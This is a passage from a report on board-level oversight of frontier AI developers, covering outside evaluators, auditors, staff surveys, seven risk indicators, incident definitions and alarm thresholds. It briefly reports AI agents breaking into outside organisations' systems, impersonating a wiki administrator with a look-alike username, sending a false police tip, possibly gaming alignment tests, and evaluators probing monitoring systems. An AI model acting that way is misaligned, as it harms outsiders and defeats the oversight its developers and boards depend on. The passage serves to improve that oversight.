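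Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but may not reveal the removed information.

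Inside access already seems to help evaluators. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which evaluators spent three weeks attacking the developer's systems for monitoring its own agents. The evaluators found new weaknesses in both cases. Access also brings risks for the company, since every outsider with confidential information is another target for thieves. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models this year and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

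Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

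The objection about authority is strong if METR is supposed to protect the public, because the company can end the arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. It is weaker if the evaluators work for the board, which needs only to ensure that the chief executive cannot dismiss them and can write that into their contract. Social ties are harder to deal with, though a second evaluator would help, as would changing the people every few years.

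Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in October that monitoring is Anthropic's weak point. He credits the company with leading the industry in writing safety rules and with being clear about how it applies them. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so they could resist shareholders who wanted profit at the expense of safety. But directors can be independent of shareholders and still not know when something has gone wrong. In corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew well before outsiders did. Anthropic's prospectus adds a newer problem, that the company may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

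Evaluators inside the company could close much of that gap, but it does not seem to be public whether Anthropic's evaluators report to its board. Public descriptions of the arrangement mostly cover what the evaluators may see and publish. The trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk report but had not done so for the August one, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such a review would be much closer to board ownership than one that executives arrange, because the reviewer's client would be the body that elects most of the directors.

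The difference matters most for redactions. METR reports that Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason to keep evidence from competitors, but not from directors. Directors should also meet the evaluators regularly without executives present.

### Hired auditors and government institutes

A hired auditor checks a company's claims for a fee, usually against an agreed standard. The auditors or evaluators that developers have promised to bring in under the White House accord may be hired on these terms. Financial audits show how this arrangement can go wrong. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost the firm more than its audit fee. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002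 made the audit committees of listed American companies, rather than their executives, responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. Boards could adopt the same rule for AI audits without waiting for a law.

Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture also earns money by helping clients deploy AI, so a board that hired it would need to know how much of that business involves the developer's products.

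AI auditors also lack standards to audit against. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An auditor can verify that a developer followed its own rules, but can't yet certify that the rules are good enough. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, warned in October that inconsistent methods also make evaluators' results hard to compare. A board that changes its auditor should therefore have the old and new auditors run the same tests once.

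Government institutes do not depend on developers for money. The UK AI Security Institute has also found things that companies would want to know, such as Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions. However, it relies largely on developers' cooperation for access, and its priorities follow the government's. In February 2025 the British government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and moved its focus to security, away from subjects such as bias. A board cannot appoint such an institute or set its definitions, so it cannot rely on one for a regular indicator, but it can insist that the directors receive any findings about the company's models in full.

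### What employees could tell the board

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

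"Many" could mean 5 percent of the staff or 60 percent, and the directors need to know which. A confidential survey could tell them, and show whether the share was growing. The board should write the questions, and an outside firm should collect the answers and send the results straight to a board committee. For example, the survey could ask:

- Would you release our strongest internal model today with its current safeguards?
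- In the past three months, have you seen anyone skip a required safety test?
- Could you report a safety problem without harming your career?

Suppose 600 of 1,000 technical employees reply, and 30 percent of them would not release the model. The share of all 1,000 who oppose release could be anywhere from 18 percent, if everyone who didn't reply would release it, to 58 percent, if none of them would. Worried employees may be more likely to reply, while those who own shares may prefer not to delay a profitable release. A change from one survey to the next is therefore more informative than a single result, provided the questions and the response rate stay about the same. The outside firm should withhold results for very small teams, where a manager could guess who had complained.

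Employees can report what they have seen more reliably than they can estimate their own productivity. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR thought that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right because they measure different things, but a board that used the first to measure the company's progress would be badly wrong. The employees voted with emoji reactions, which colleagues can see, so a board should not collect sensitive opinions that way.

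Surveys run only a few times a year, so employees also need a way to report urgent problems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and several colleagues supported him. Directors should be able to hear such concerns before the public does. Sarbanes-Oxley already requires the audit committees of listed companies to let employees raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. A developer could extend the same channel to AI safety, with internal audit as the contact point that Schuett suggests. As with incidents, a higher count may be good news. It could mean that employees have started to trust the channel, so the committee should also track how many reports were justified and how long each one stayed open.

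### Whether directors could understand the figures

Most directors are not AI researchers, and even researchers find some of this material hard. METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of these assumptions about equally consistent with the data. If a board had set a threshold of 2, few directors could decide without help whether the company had crossed it.

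The board can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing simple indicators. Any director can understand a delay in reporting an incident, or the share of safeguard tests that found a serious weakness. Capability figures will still need interpretation, and directors who ask management to interpret them lose much of the benefit of having an independent source.

The board could instead hire its own adviser. Sarbanes-Oxley gives the audit committees of listed companies the authority to do so at the company's expense, and boards already use their own consultants to advise on executives' pay. A part-time adviser working three days per meeting, for seven meetings a year, would cost $105,000 a year at $5,000 a day. A permanent staff of three would cost $3 million a year, at $1 million each to compete with AI researchers' salaries. These prices are assumptions, but even the larger sum is less than 1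 percent of the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in evaluation, so cost is a weak objection for a frontier developer. A company that only uses AI could probably manage with the part-time adviser.

More seriously, directors might come to depend on the adviser as they once depended on the chief executive. An adviser who hopes for a job at the company may also soften bad news. The board can limit both risks by appointing the adviser for a fixed term, barring them from joining the company for two years afterwards, and inviting management to dispute their interpretation of the evidence in front of the directors. It should also have at least one director who can follow that argument, since the adviser can explain the evidence but cannot vote on how to respond.

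## A worked set of seven indicators

Only about 15 percent of boards receive AI metrics, according to McKinsey's *The AI reckoning*. In a survey behind PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), only 18 percent of directors rated the metrics linking AI's results and risks to business performance as good or excellent. Several associations, consultancies and training bodies have published lists of what boards should ask for. A frontier developer needs a different set of indicators, because these lists mostly cover how well a company uses AI and leave management to supply the figures.

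### Existing lists

Sandlin and colleagues, writing for the National Association of Corporate Directors, suggest 11 measures, including the revenue or savings from AI, the number of outside AI tools in use and the training budget. PwC suggests 13, such as the share of employees who use approved AI tools every day. Gartner's *8 Questions Boards of Directors Must Ask to Evaluate an AI Strategy* gives about 30 measures for questions that management should answer regularly.

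At most two of the 24 measures from PwC and from Sandlin and colleagues would involve someone independent of management. PwC measures the share of high-risk systems that pass testing and receive an independent assessment. Sandlin and colleagues count the unsanctioned AI tools that audits find, and this measure would qualify if the auditors report to the board. PwC also counts significant incidents, but only those that reach senior leadership, so a low count could mean that staff are not passing incidents on.

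None of the 24 tracks AI progress outside the company. That is reasonable for a retailer deciding whether its chatbot pays for itself, but a company's risks can also change when someone else releases a model. A few publications do cover outside developments. McKinsey suggests that cautious adopters should track the AI their competitors use. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, proposes a quarterly check on "threat parity", meaning whether the company's defences are improving as fast as AI-powered attacks. *Five AI risk signals boards can't afford to miss* (Nelson, 2026) explains what the findings of an international scientific report on AI mean for directors.

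*Board-Level Metrics for Measuring AI Accountability* (2026), from the cybersecurity training body EC-Council, is closest to the approach taken here. It recommends a small, stable set of measures that lead to action, and it includes a count of exceptions to the company's rules. But it gives about 17 examples, and most of the data would come from the managers who run the projects.

### The seven indicators

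The set below is for a frontier developer. It was assembled for this report from the measures and suppliers in the previous sections, and no board is known to have tried it. Indicators 1 to 3 track how capable AI is becoming, and 4 to 7 track how well the company controls it.

| Indicator | Question it answers | Supplier | How often the board reads it | Most likely way to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
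| 1. Time horizon of the best public model and of the company's best internal model | How long a task can AI now complete? | Outside evaluator | Every meeting | Directors treat a result on software tasks as a result on all work |
| 2. Gap between the company's internal and released models, in months | How far is the company's own AI ahead of what it sells? | Outside evaluator | Every meeting | The gap shrinks because the company has released its strongest model |
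| 3. Share of AI research done without human steering | How much of the research do people still direct? | Internal audit, from a random sample of tasks | Quarterly | Staff count a quick look at the result as steering |
| 4. Serious incidents, with days to detection and days to the board | Has the company's AI caused harm, and how soon did directors know? | Internal audit, from company logs | Within a day of detection, and at every meeting | Better detection looks like worse safety |
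| 5. Share of independent safeguard tests that found a serious weakness, with days to repair | Do the safeguards work? | Outside testers | Twice a year | Shorter or easier tests find less |
| 6. Exceptions to the company's own safety rules | Does the company do what it has promised? | Internal audit | Every meeting | Staff stop recording exceptions, or management relaxes the rules |
| 7. Safety claims that an outside reviewer found unsupported, with overdue recommendations | Can directors rely on the company's safety reports? | Outside reviewer | After each risk report | The company makes fewer or vaguer claims |

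Indicators 1 and 2 use different comparisons. Suppose the best public model from any developer has a 27-hour horizon, the company's best released model has an 18-hour horizon, and its best internal model has a 40-hour horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the internal model is about four months ahead of the company's best released model but only two months ahead of the best public model. If the company is holding the internal model back because criminals might misuse it, the company has about two months to prepare before criminals can probably get something similar elsewhere.

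Looking only at public models can also give a misleading picture of the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, someone who did this for Anthropic could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to about 1.9 times. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* urges developers to disclose dangerous capabilities even in models they have not released. Directors should certainly know about these capabilities.

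For indicator 3, METR urged the American government to measure the automation of research at leading AI developers in its comment on the AI action plan. The auditors should weight each task by the time a person would need for it, so that correcting a typo does not count as much as a week-long experiment. If AI does a share *s* of the work in almost no time, and people take as long as before over the rest, research can go at most

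1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. A share of 50 percent allows research to double in speed, 80 percent allows five times the speed, and 90 percent allows ten. The rise from 80 to 90 percent therefore matters as much as the rise from zero to 50.

The amount of code a company produces is a poor substitute for this indicator. One commenter on an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa reported testing product ideas faster with AI but finding good ones about as often as before. Even indicator 3 does not show whether research is speeding up, so the board should also commission a deeper study once a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic involved about 15 interviews and took a small team 11 weeks. That is longer than the usual gap between board meetings. The estimated acceleration also depended on the comparison, falling from about 2 to 1.4 when METR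 included other developers' models.

Indicator 5 needs testers who do not share their methods with the people training the models. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the alignment tests the company reports.

The auditors should look for unreported exceptions as well as counting those that staff report, because EC-Council rightly considers silent exceptions more worrying than visible ones. They should also record how long each exception has been open, because a count of new exceptions would include a long-running one only once. EC-Council gives the example of a project that launches on the understanding that someone will document its data later, and is still running without documentation six months after launch.

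Reviewers can count the claims for indicator 7 by judging a report claim by claim, as METR did in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An unsupported claim may still be true, as METR (2026) found with Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research. A high count of unsupported claims therefore casts doubt on the company's reasoning, but does not by itself mean the models are dangerous.

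Cotra's more basic objection is that AI companies do not usually make structured, standard claims that can be cleanly verified or disproved. A company could also improve its result by claiming less. If a reviewer rejects 3 of 12 claims one year and 1 of 5 the next, the number of rejected claims falls by two-thirds, but the share falls only from 25 to 20 percent. The board should decide in advance which claims every risk report must make, including numbers where possible. The committee should also set a deadline for each of the reviewer's recommendations, since otherwise none can become overdue.

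### The definition sheet for serious incidents

A definition sheet fixes what an indicator means before anyone knows the next result. The sheet below is for indicator 4 at an imaginary developer, and its threshold levels and dates are examples.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Has the company's AI caused serious harm or exceeded its limits, and how soon did directors know? |
| What counts | An AI system entered outsiders' systems without permission, exposed private data, impersonated a real person, caused costly damage, contributed to a death or the failure of an essential service, or kept running when the company tried to shut it down |
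| What does not count | Near misses and minor incidents, which have their own totals below the main figure |
| Unit | One incident for each organisation or group of people affected, however many agents took part |
| Days to detection | From the first unauthorised action until any employee or automated alert first records it, even if nobody yet understands it |
| Days to the board | From that first record until every member of the board's risk committee has received a message about it |
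| Period | The past 12 months next to the 12 before, by the date the incident happened |
| Source | Agent logs, monitoring alerts, security reports and complaints from outsiders |
| Supplier | The head of internal audit, who reports to the risk committee; an outside evaluator checks a sample every year |
| Frequency | Within 24 hours of detection for each incident; full figures at every board meeting |
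| Who sees it | All directors and the chief executive, at the same time |
| Threshold | Any death, essential service failure or failed shutdown; two serious incidents with different causes within six months; more than seven days to detection; or more than one day to the board |
| Decision it serves | Whether the activity that led to the incident may continue, and on what conditions |
| Figures shown next to it | Number of agents and distinct causes; incidents per million agent-hours; share of staged violations that the monitors caught; days until the company told those affected; longest delay still running |
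| Likely errors | Better detection raises the count; a late discovery changes earlier periods |
| Unclear cases | The auditor uses the more serious class and records the reason |
| Changes | Only by a recorded vote of the board; the old series continues for a year |
| Adopted and next reviewed | 15 January 2027; January 2028 |

On this sheet, Anthropic's four break-ins would count as four serious incidents with one underlying cause, so they would not cross the threshold for two incidents with different causes. They would cross the detection threshold, since at least two went unnoticed for months. A single threshold for the number of incidents would not have revealed the slow detection.

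The episode at a German wiki is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents used the site as a message board, which an auditor might reasonably call a minor incident because a wiki's owner can usually reverse unwanted edits. But *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that from 26 May the agents also made edits under an administrator's name. One of their accounts appeared to use the administrator's username with a Cyrillic letter in place of an identical-looking Latin one. Under the sheet, this is a serious incident, because people who trust the administrator could act on a message from an AI agent. OpenAI apparently knew about the episode for months before it became public. There seems to be no public record of when its directors learned of it.

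### Why seven and not thirty

A longer list would cover more risks but leave directors less time to examine each one. Directors spend about four hours reading a board pack. At five minutes each, seven indicators would take 35 minutes and thirty would take two and a half hours. *The Board AI Briefing* recommends a similar limit of six metrics, three risk indicators and one decision on two pages for mid-sized companies. It warns that anything longer creates an illusion of oversight.

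False alarms are another reason to keep the set small. The seven indicators contain twelve main figures, because four of them have more than one. If each figure independently has a 5 percent chance of crossing its threshold by accident at any meeting, at least one of the twelve will do so at 46 percent of meetings. With thirty figures, that rises to 79 percent. Over seven meetings a year, a board would have about four false alarms with twelve figures and ten or eleven with thirty. Directors who face an alarm at most meetings will probably stop taking them seriously.

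The exact number is still a matter of judgement, and six or eight might work as well. A measure should earn its place by helping the board to make a decision that no other indicator already covers. That rule excludes some popular candidates:

- Return on AI spending matters to any business, but a developer could earn an excellent return on a model that it cannot control. The figure belongs on the management dashboard.
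- Staff training rates show who completed a course. They do not show whether anyone then followed the rules, which indicator 6 measures more directly.
- Single benchmark scores go out of date too quickly for a set that should stay stable for years.
- Staff survey results are useful as a source of questions and warnings, but it is hard to agree in advance what a particular percentage should trigger.

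Leaving out surveys is the most debatable of these choices. Employees may notice a danger before it appears in any log, and a board that trusts its survey could reasonably use it instead of indicator 7.

### A version for companies that only use AI

A bank or hospital group does not train frontier models, so it has no internal model to compare with a released one and little AI research to automate. Its main risks come from the tasks it gives to AI, the companies that supply it, and outsiders who use AI against it.

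| Developer's indicator | Version for a bank or hospital group | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time horizons | Keep, for the best public model only | Outside evaluator's published figures |
| 2. Gap between internal and released models | Replace with the share of critical processes in which AI acts without human approval | Internal audit |
| 3. Share of research without human steering | Replace with the share of critical processes that depend on one supplier | Internal audit |
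| 4. Serious incidents | Keep, and include incidents at suppliers that affect its customers or patients | Internal audit |
| 5. Safeguard tests | Narrow to the AI systems it runs | Outside testers |
| 6. Exceptions to safety rules | Keep | Internal audit |
| 7. Unsupported safety claims | Narrow to claims about its own systems | Outside reviewer |

A bank has reason to track the ability of AI models it did not build. On 7 April 2026 the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called the chief executives of America's largest banks to an emergency meeting about one such model. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, it could hack major corporations on its own and had found thousands of software flaws that people had missed. Nelson reports that an AI agent in a hacking competition identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software and finished in the top 5 percent of more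 than 400 teams. A bank's board could require a new test of the bank's defences when the public time horizon crosses a threshold. The horizon is only a rough guide to hacking ability, so the board should also ask its security testers for a specific measure.

The share of critical processes in which AI acts alone depends on how the board defines human approval. If AI acts alone in 6 of a hospital group's 40 critical processes, the share is 15 percent. But a clerk who approves 300 AI decisions an hour has 12 seconds for each, and may not be checking anything. Gartner suggests tracking how often people override the AI. This helps, but a falling rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that people have stopped looking. Auditors can tell the difference by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

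Sandlin and colleagues measure the share of AI spending that goes to the three largest suppliers, but this can understate dependence because a cheap service can be essential. Nelson adds that a few underlying models now support many products. If a hospital group buys AI for its critical processes from five suppliers in equal parts, and four of them use the same model, its dependence on that model's developer is 80 percent, even though each supplier provides only 20 percent. The board should count the critical processes that would stop if one developer's models became unavailable for a day, and ask the auditors to confirm the count with a drill.

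An incident count is unreliable if the company does not know where it uses AI. In Deloitte's *Board oversight of AI trends* (2025), 22 percent of large companies and 10 percent of mid-sized ones reported that the board or a committee regularly received an inventory of the AI in use, though the sample was only 80 companies. A board that lacks an inventory should get one before it adopts the rest of the indicators. McKinsey describes a regional healthcare system whose board asks the chief executive for a map of all AI pilots every quarter. That is a good start, and internal audit could check the map for missing systems.

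For indicator 7, the reviewer would check statements such as a hospital's promise that a doctor reads every AI-written discharge letter. A director interviewed for Deloitte's *Navigating uncertainty* expects outside reviews of AI to become normal, as they have for cybersecurity, particularly where companies say publicly that they meet a standard. A bank or hospital group cannot check most of its supplier's claims about the underlying model, but it can ask for the supplier's outside reviews and require prompt notice of incidents in the contract.

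### The false-comfort objection

A small set of indicators may make directors feel safe from risks that it does not measure. All seven could look good while a developer's models help someone build a biological weapon, or harm vulnerable users in ways that nobody records as an incident. Nora Denzel, a director at the chipmaker AMD, uses the term "vibe governance" for the comfort a board takes from having a policy, a framework, training and a tool, without evidence that its controls work. CLS Blue Sky Blog quotes the term to criticize current practice, but the term could apply equally well to a page of indicators. Boeing's worker-safety figures could have given its directors the same comfort about its aircraft.

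The objection is strongest for the risk that AI systems might try to undermine human control. No indicator in the set measures this risk directly because, as Cotra notes, there is no settled way to measure it. Indicators 4 and 5 would detect some early signs, but a model that behaved well until it had the chance to do serious damage could leave both unchanged.

Adding more indicators would help only with risks that someone already knows how to measure. It could also make the false comfort worse, since thirty measures look more complete than seven. An easier precaution is to list the three largest unmeasured risks on the same page as the results, and to have the outside evaluator choose them.

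Once a year, the board should also ask what the set would have missed. Internal audit and the outside evaluator would each list the year's most important AI events, at the company and elsewhere, and work out which indicators would have moved and when. The table does this for five events of 2026, assuming the developers involved had already been using the set.

| Event | What the set would probably have shown |
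|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | A warning from indicator 6 two weeks earlier, if a rule had required staff to stop the test after the June alert |
| Claude models broke into four organisations' systems | Nothing until Anthropic searched its records, then four incidents and long detection times in indicator 4 |
| Anthropic's models plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by 15 July | Perhaps a rise in indicator 3; a finding in indicator 7 only after an outside review |
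| A Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Nothing in the main figure for indicator 4, because the incident was minor |
| Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI came to doubt that their strongest models were safe to release | Nothing, because the set leaves out staff surveys |

The set would have given a clear early warning of at most one event and missed two entirely. Even this result overstates how well the set would perform, because the definitions were written with several of these events in mind. A board would learn more if people who did not design the set chose the events.

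The board need not change the set after every miss. The false tip did little damage, so the board can accept having missed it. The employees' doubts are a better reason for a change, especially if they later prove justified. A board that adds an indicator should normally remove another to keep the list short, and record which risk it will now watch less closely.

The exercise covers only events that somebody has noticed. The January break-in by a Claude model came to light in August, so a review held in June would have left it out. The board should therefore ask the question again about earlier years and add any events that have since come to light.

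## Following the indicators across meetings, years and directors

Boards meet on a fixed calendar, and AI can change a great deal between two meetings. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly meetings, 10 in a year and 1,000 during a director's three-year term. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

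This is arithmetic and not a forecast. A thousandfold increase would take the best public models from 27 hours to about 27,600 hours, nearly 14 years of full-time work, and nobody has a test with tasks that long. The measure may stop making sense well before that point. Cotra points out that a team can divide a month's work far more easily than an hour of debugging, so many year-long projects may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. An AI system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of almost any size, and further doublings would mean little. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

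The doubling time also depends on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update of its test, gives 196 days for the trend since 2019 and 89 for the trend since 2024.

| Doubling time | Growth in a quarter | Growth in a year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | 48 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 17 times | 5,300 times |

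Other measures do not show which row is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures but could not determine a precise rate.

### Setting the alarm early enough

If a threshold requires a safeguard that takes months to build, the board needs a warning set at a lower level. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes a "Yellow Line" that gives warning before a model reaches the "Red Line" of extreme risk. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues for a significant buffer between the capabilities that a project must report and those that would make it pause.

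A board can calculate how large the buffer should be. Let T be the horizon by which a safeguard must work, L the number of months the response takes, and d the doubling time in months. If the horizon is H when the alarm sounds, it will be H × 2^(L/d) when the response is ready. Setting this equal to T and solving for H gives

alarm level = T × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose a developer needs stronger protection against theft before its best internal model reaches a 100-hour horizon, and building that protection takes six months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the alarm should be set at 100 × 2^(−6/3.6), or about 32 hours. If directors see the figure only at quarterly meetings, they may learn of a crossing three months late. The lead time L is then nine months, and the alarm level falls to about 18 hours.

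The 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November lies between these two levels. At the current pace, going from 27 hours to 100 takes 6.8 months. Directors who heard at once would have a few weeks to spare on a six-month job, but those who heard three months later would have only 3.8 months to do it.

L should include every delay. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a horizon, and the papers for a meeting may be finalized two weeks before it. Adding a month to L for both delays lowers the alarm from 18 hours to 15. Limited testing adds a delay that is harder to see. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) infers that if new models appear safe but have had little testing, testers are probably underestimating the risk and may discover it late.

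The horizon also rises in steps, roughly doubling from one model to the next with 110 days between major releases. A company whose last model reached 31 hours, just under the alarm, might find that its next one reaches 62. It would then have two and a half months to respond instead of six. Testing partly trained versions of the next model would give the board an earlier reading.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes a steady doubling time. For the same safeguard and a three-month wait, the alarm should be set at 38 hours if the doubling time is 196 days, and at 12 hours if it is 89 days. If the pace doubled just after the alarm, the horizon would go from 18 hours to 100 in four and a half months instead of nine. That is a realistic concern. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before. A board should use the shortest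 doubling time it finds plausible, and accept that the company may sometimes pay for a safeguard earlier than necessary.

L is also a guess if nobody has built the safeguard before. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that it is hard to foresee which safeguards will suit capabilities far beyond today's. It makes sense to set alarms for the next threshold or two and leave the more distant ones for the annual review.

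### Which indicators need alerts between meetings

An indicator needs alerts if it can change, or the harm it tracks can spread, before the next board meeting. Four of the seven indicators clearly need them. Time horizons and the gap between internal and released models change when a new model appears, so the outside evaluator should test each new best model soon after staff start using it and write to directors if a result crosses an alarm level. Serious incidents already have a 24-hour rule. The percentage from safeguard tests can wait for the half-yearly report, but directors should hear at once about a serious weakness in a safeguard the company relies on.

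Most exceptions can wait for the next meeting, unless the company is about to release a model without a required test. The share of AI research done without human steering and the count of unsupported safety claims come from samples and reviews that take weeks, so waiting a few more weeks matters less. The auditors should still take an extra sample of research work when staff switch to a much stronger internal model.

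An alert needs to include only the indicator's value, the level it crossed and how certain the evaluator is. The board should decide in advance who may act on an alert.

### Replacing a test that has worn out

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January 2026 with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Three weeks later it published a result for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Cotra, that model succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. On 8 May, 99 days after releasing Time Horizon 1.1, METR added its warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

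A board that simply switches to a harder test can no longer tell progress from a change of measure. It can keep the series comparable in four steps:

1. The evaluator runs the old and new versions on the same models, including several of the strongest.
2. It calculates how much the new version changes each model's result, and uses this to link the two series.
3. The board sees both versions for two meetings.
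4. The board votes on the change and records the reason and the effect on the trend.

METR's move from version 1.0 to 1.1 is a good example. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. It then estimated new horizons for 14 of its 33 models, including these six:

| Model | Horizon on version 1.0 | Horizon on version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
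| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The first change makes the pace about 26 percent faster and raises yearly growth from 4.6 times to 6.9 times. METR describes it as 20 percent more rapid progress, but 20 percent is the reduction in the doubling time. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR calculated this using its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, models it had not rerun.

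Mixing versions would have misled a board. If directors had seen GPT-5's old result of 138 minutes and then Opus 4.5's new result of 320, they would have concluded that the horizon had grown by a factor of 2.3. The factor is 2.1 if both results come from the old version and 1.5 if both come from the new one.

The simplest way to link the two versions is to use the average ratio of new results to old ones. For the five newer models in the table, the geometric mean of these ratios is 1.23, so a horizon of 173 minutes on the old version corresponds to about 212 minutes on the new one. The same factor would be badly wrong for GPT-4, so a board should not rescale its whole history with a single number.

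At the same time, METR changed the software that runs the tests, which made the causes harder to separate. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small part of the overall change. An evaluator working for a board should change one thing at a time if it can.

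METR could not rerun some old models because their developers had withdrawn them. A developer's own board can avoid this by requiring the company to keep its last few models in working order. The board should also start replacing a test early, for example when the best model solves half of the longest tasks. Version 1.1 lasted about three months, the time between quarterly meetings, before METR had to add its warning.

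### Reading uncertain figures

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method that should capture the true value 95 percent of the time. METR's intervals show how much a horizon might vary with a new set of tasks. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on version 1.0 and 2.3 times on version 1.1. The tasks added in version 1.1 therefore made the estimate much more precise.

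Two models can differ in capability even when their intervals overlap. On version 1.1, GPT-5's interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 170 to 729. Both models took the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both results. Comparing the models directly is therefore more precise than comparing their intervals.

The published intervals also leave out some errors. ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty about how long people take widens the intervals by 14 percent, and that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, equal to 1.3 to 2 months of progress at the current pace. The board should compare the central estimate with the alarm level, and order a more precise test if the upper end of the interval is above the final threshold.

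The board also needs a rule for doubtful readings. It should raise an alarm after one reading above the alarm level, and end it only after two consecutive readings below that level. If the board waited for a second quarterly reading before raising an alarm, the horizon would grow from 18 hours to 32. The board would have to lower the alarm level to 10 hours to make up for the delay.

The other danger is ending an alarm too soon. Suppose a company still detects incidents too slowly but, by luck, gets a reassuring figure in 30 percent of quarters. If one reassuring reading is enough to end the alarm, it will end wrongly 30 percent of the time. Requiring two independent readings reduces that to 9 percent, but it also makes false alarms last longer. A company with good monitoring and a 5 percent chance of a bad reading each quarter will have a false alarm in about 19 percent of years, and each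 one will last at least six months. The two readings must be independent because two analyses of the same faulty log would share its faults.

This part of the rule matters mostly for incidents and safeguards. The horizon of the best model rarely falls, because a new model does not make the old one less capable. If the figure drops, someone has probably changed the test or corrected an error.

A board's log should leave past readings unedited and show any corrected figure next to the original, with the date and reason for the correction. Otherwise, later directors could not judge whether a past decision was reasonable given what the board knew. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method on 3 March 2026, it likewise listed the correction and its date on the page with the results.

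### Forecasting before each reading

Directors can test their own understanding by writing down, before each reading, the probability that the indicator will cross a certain level. The Brier score then measures how far off they were:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

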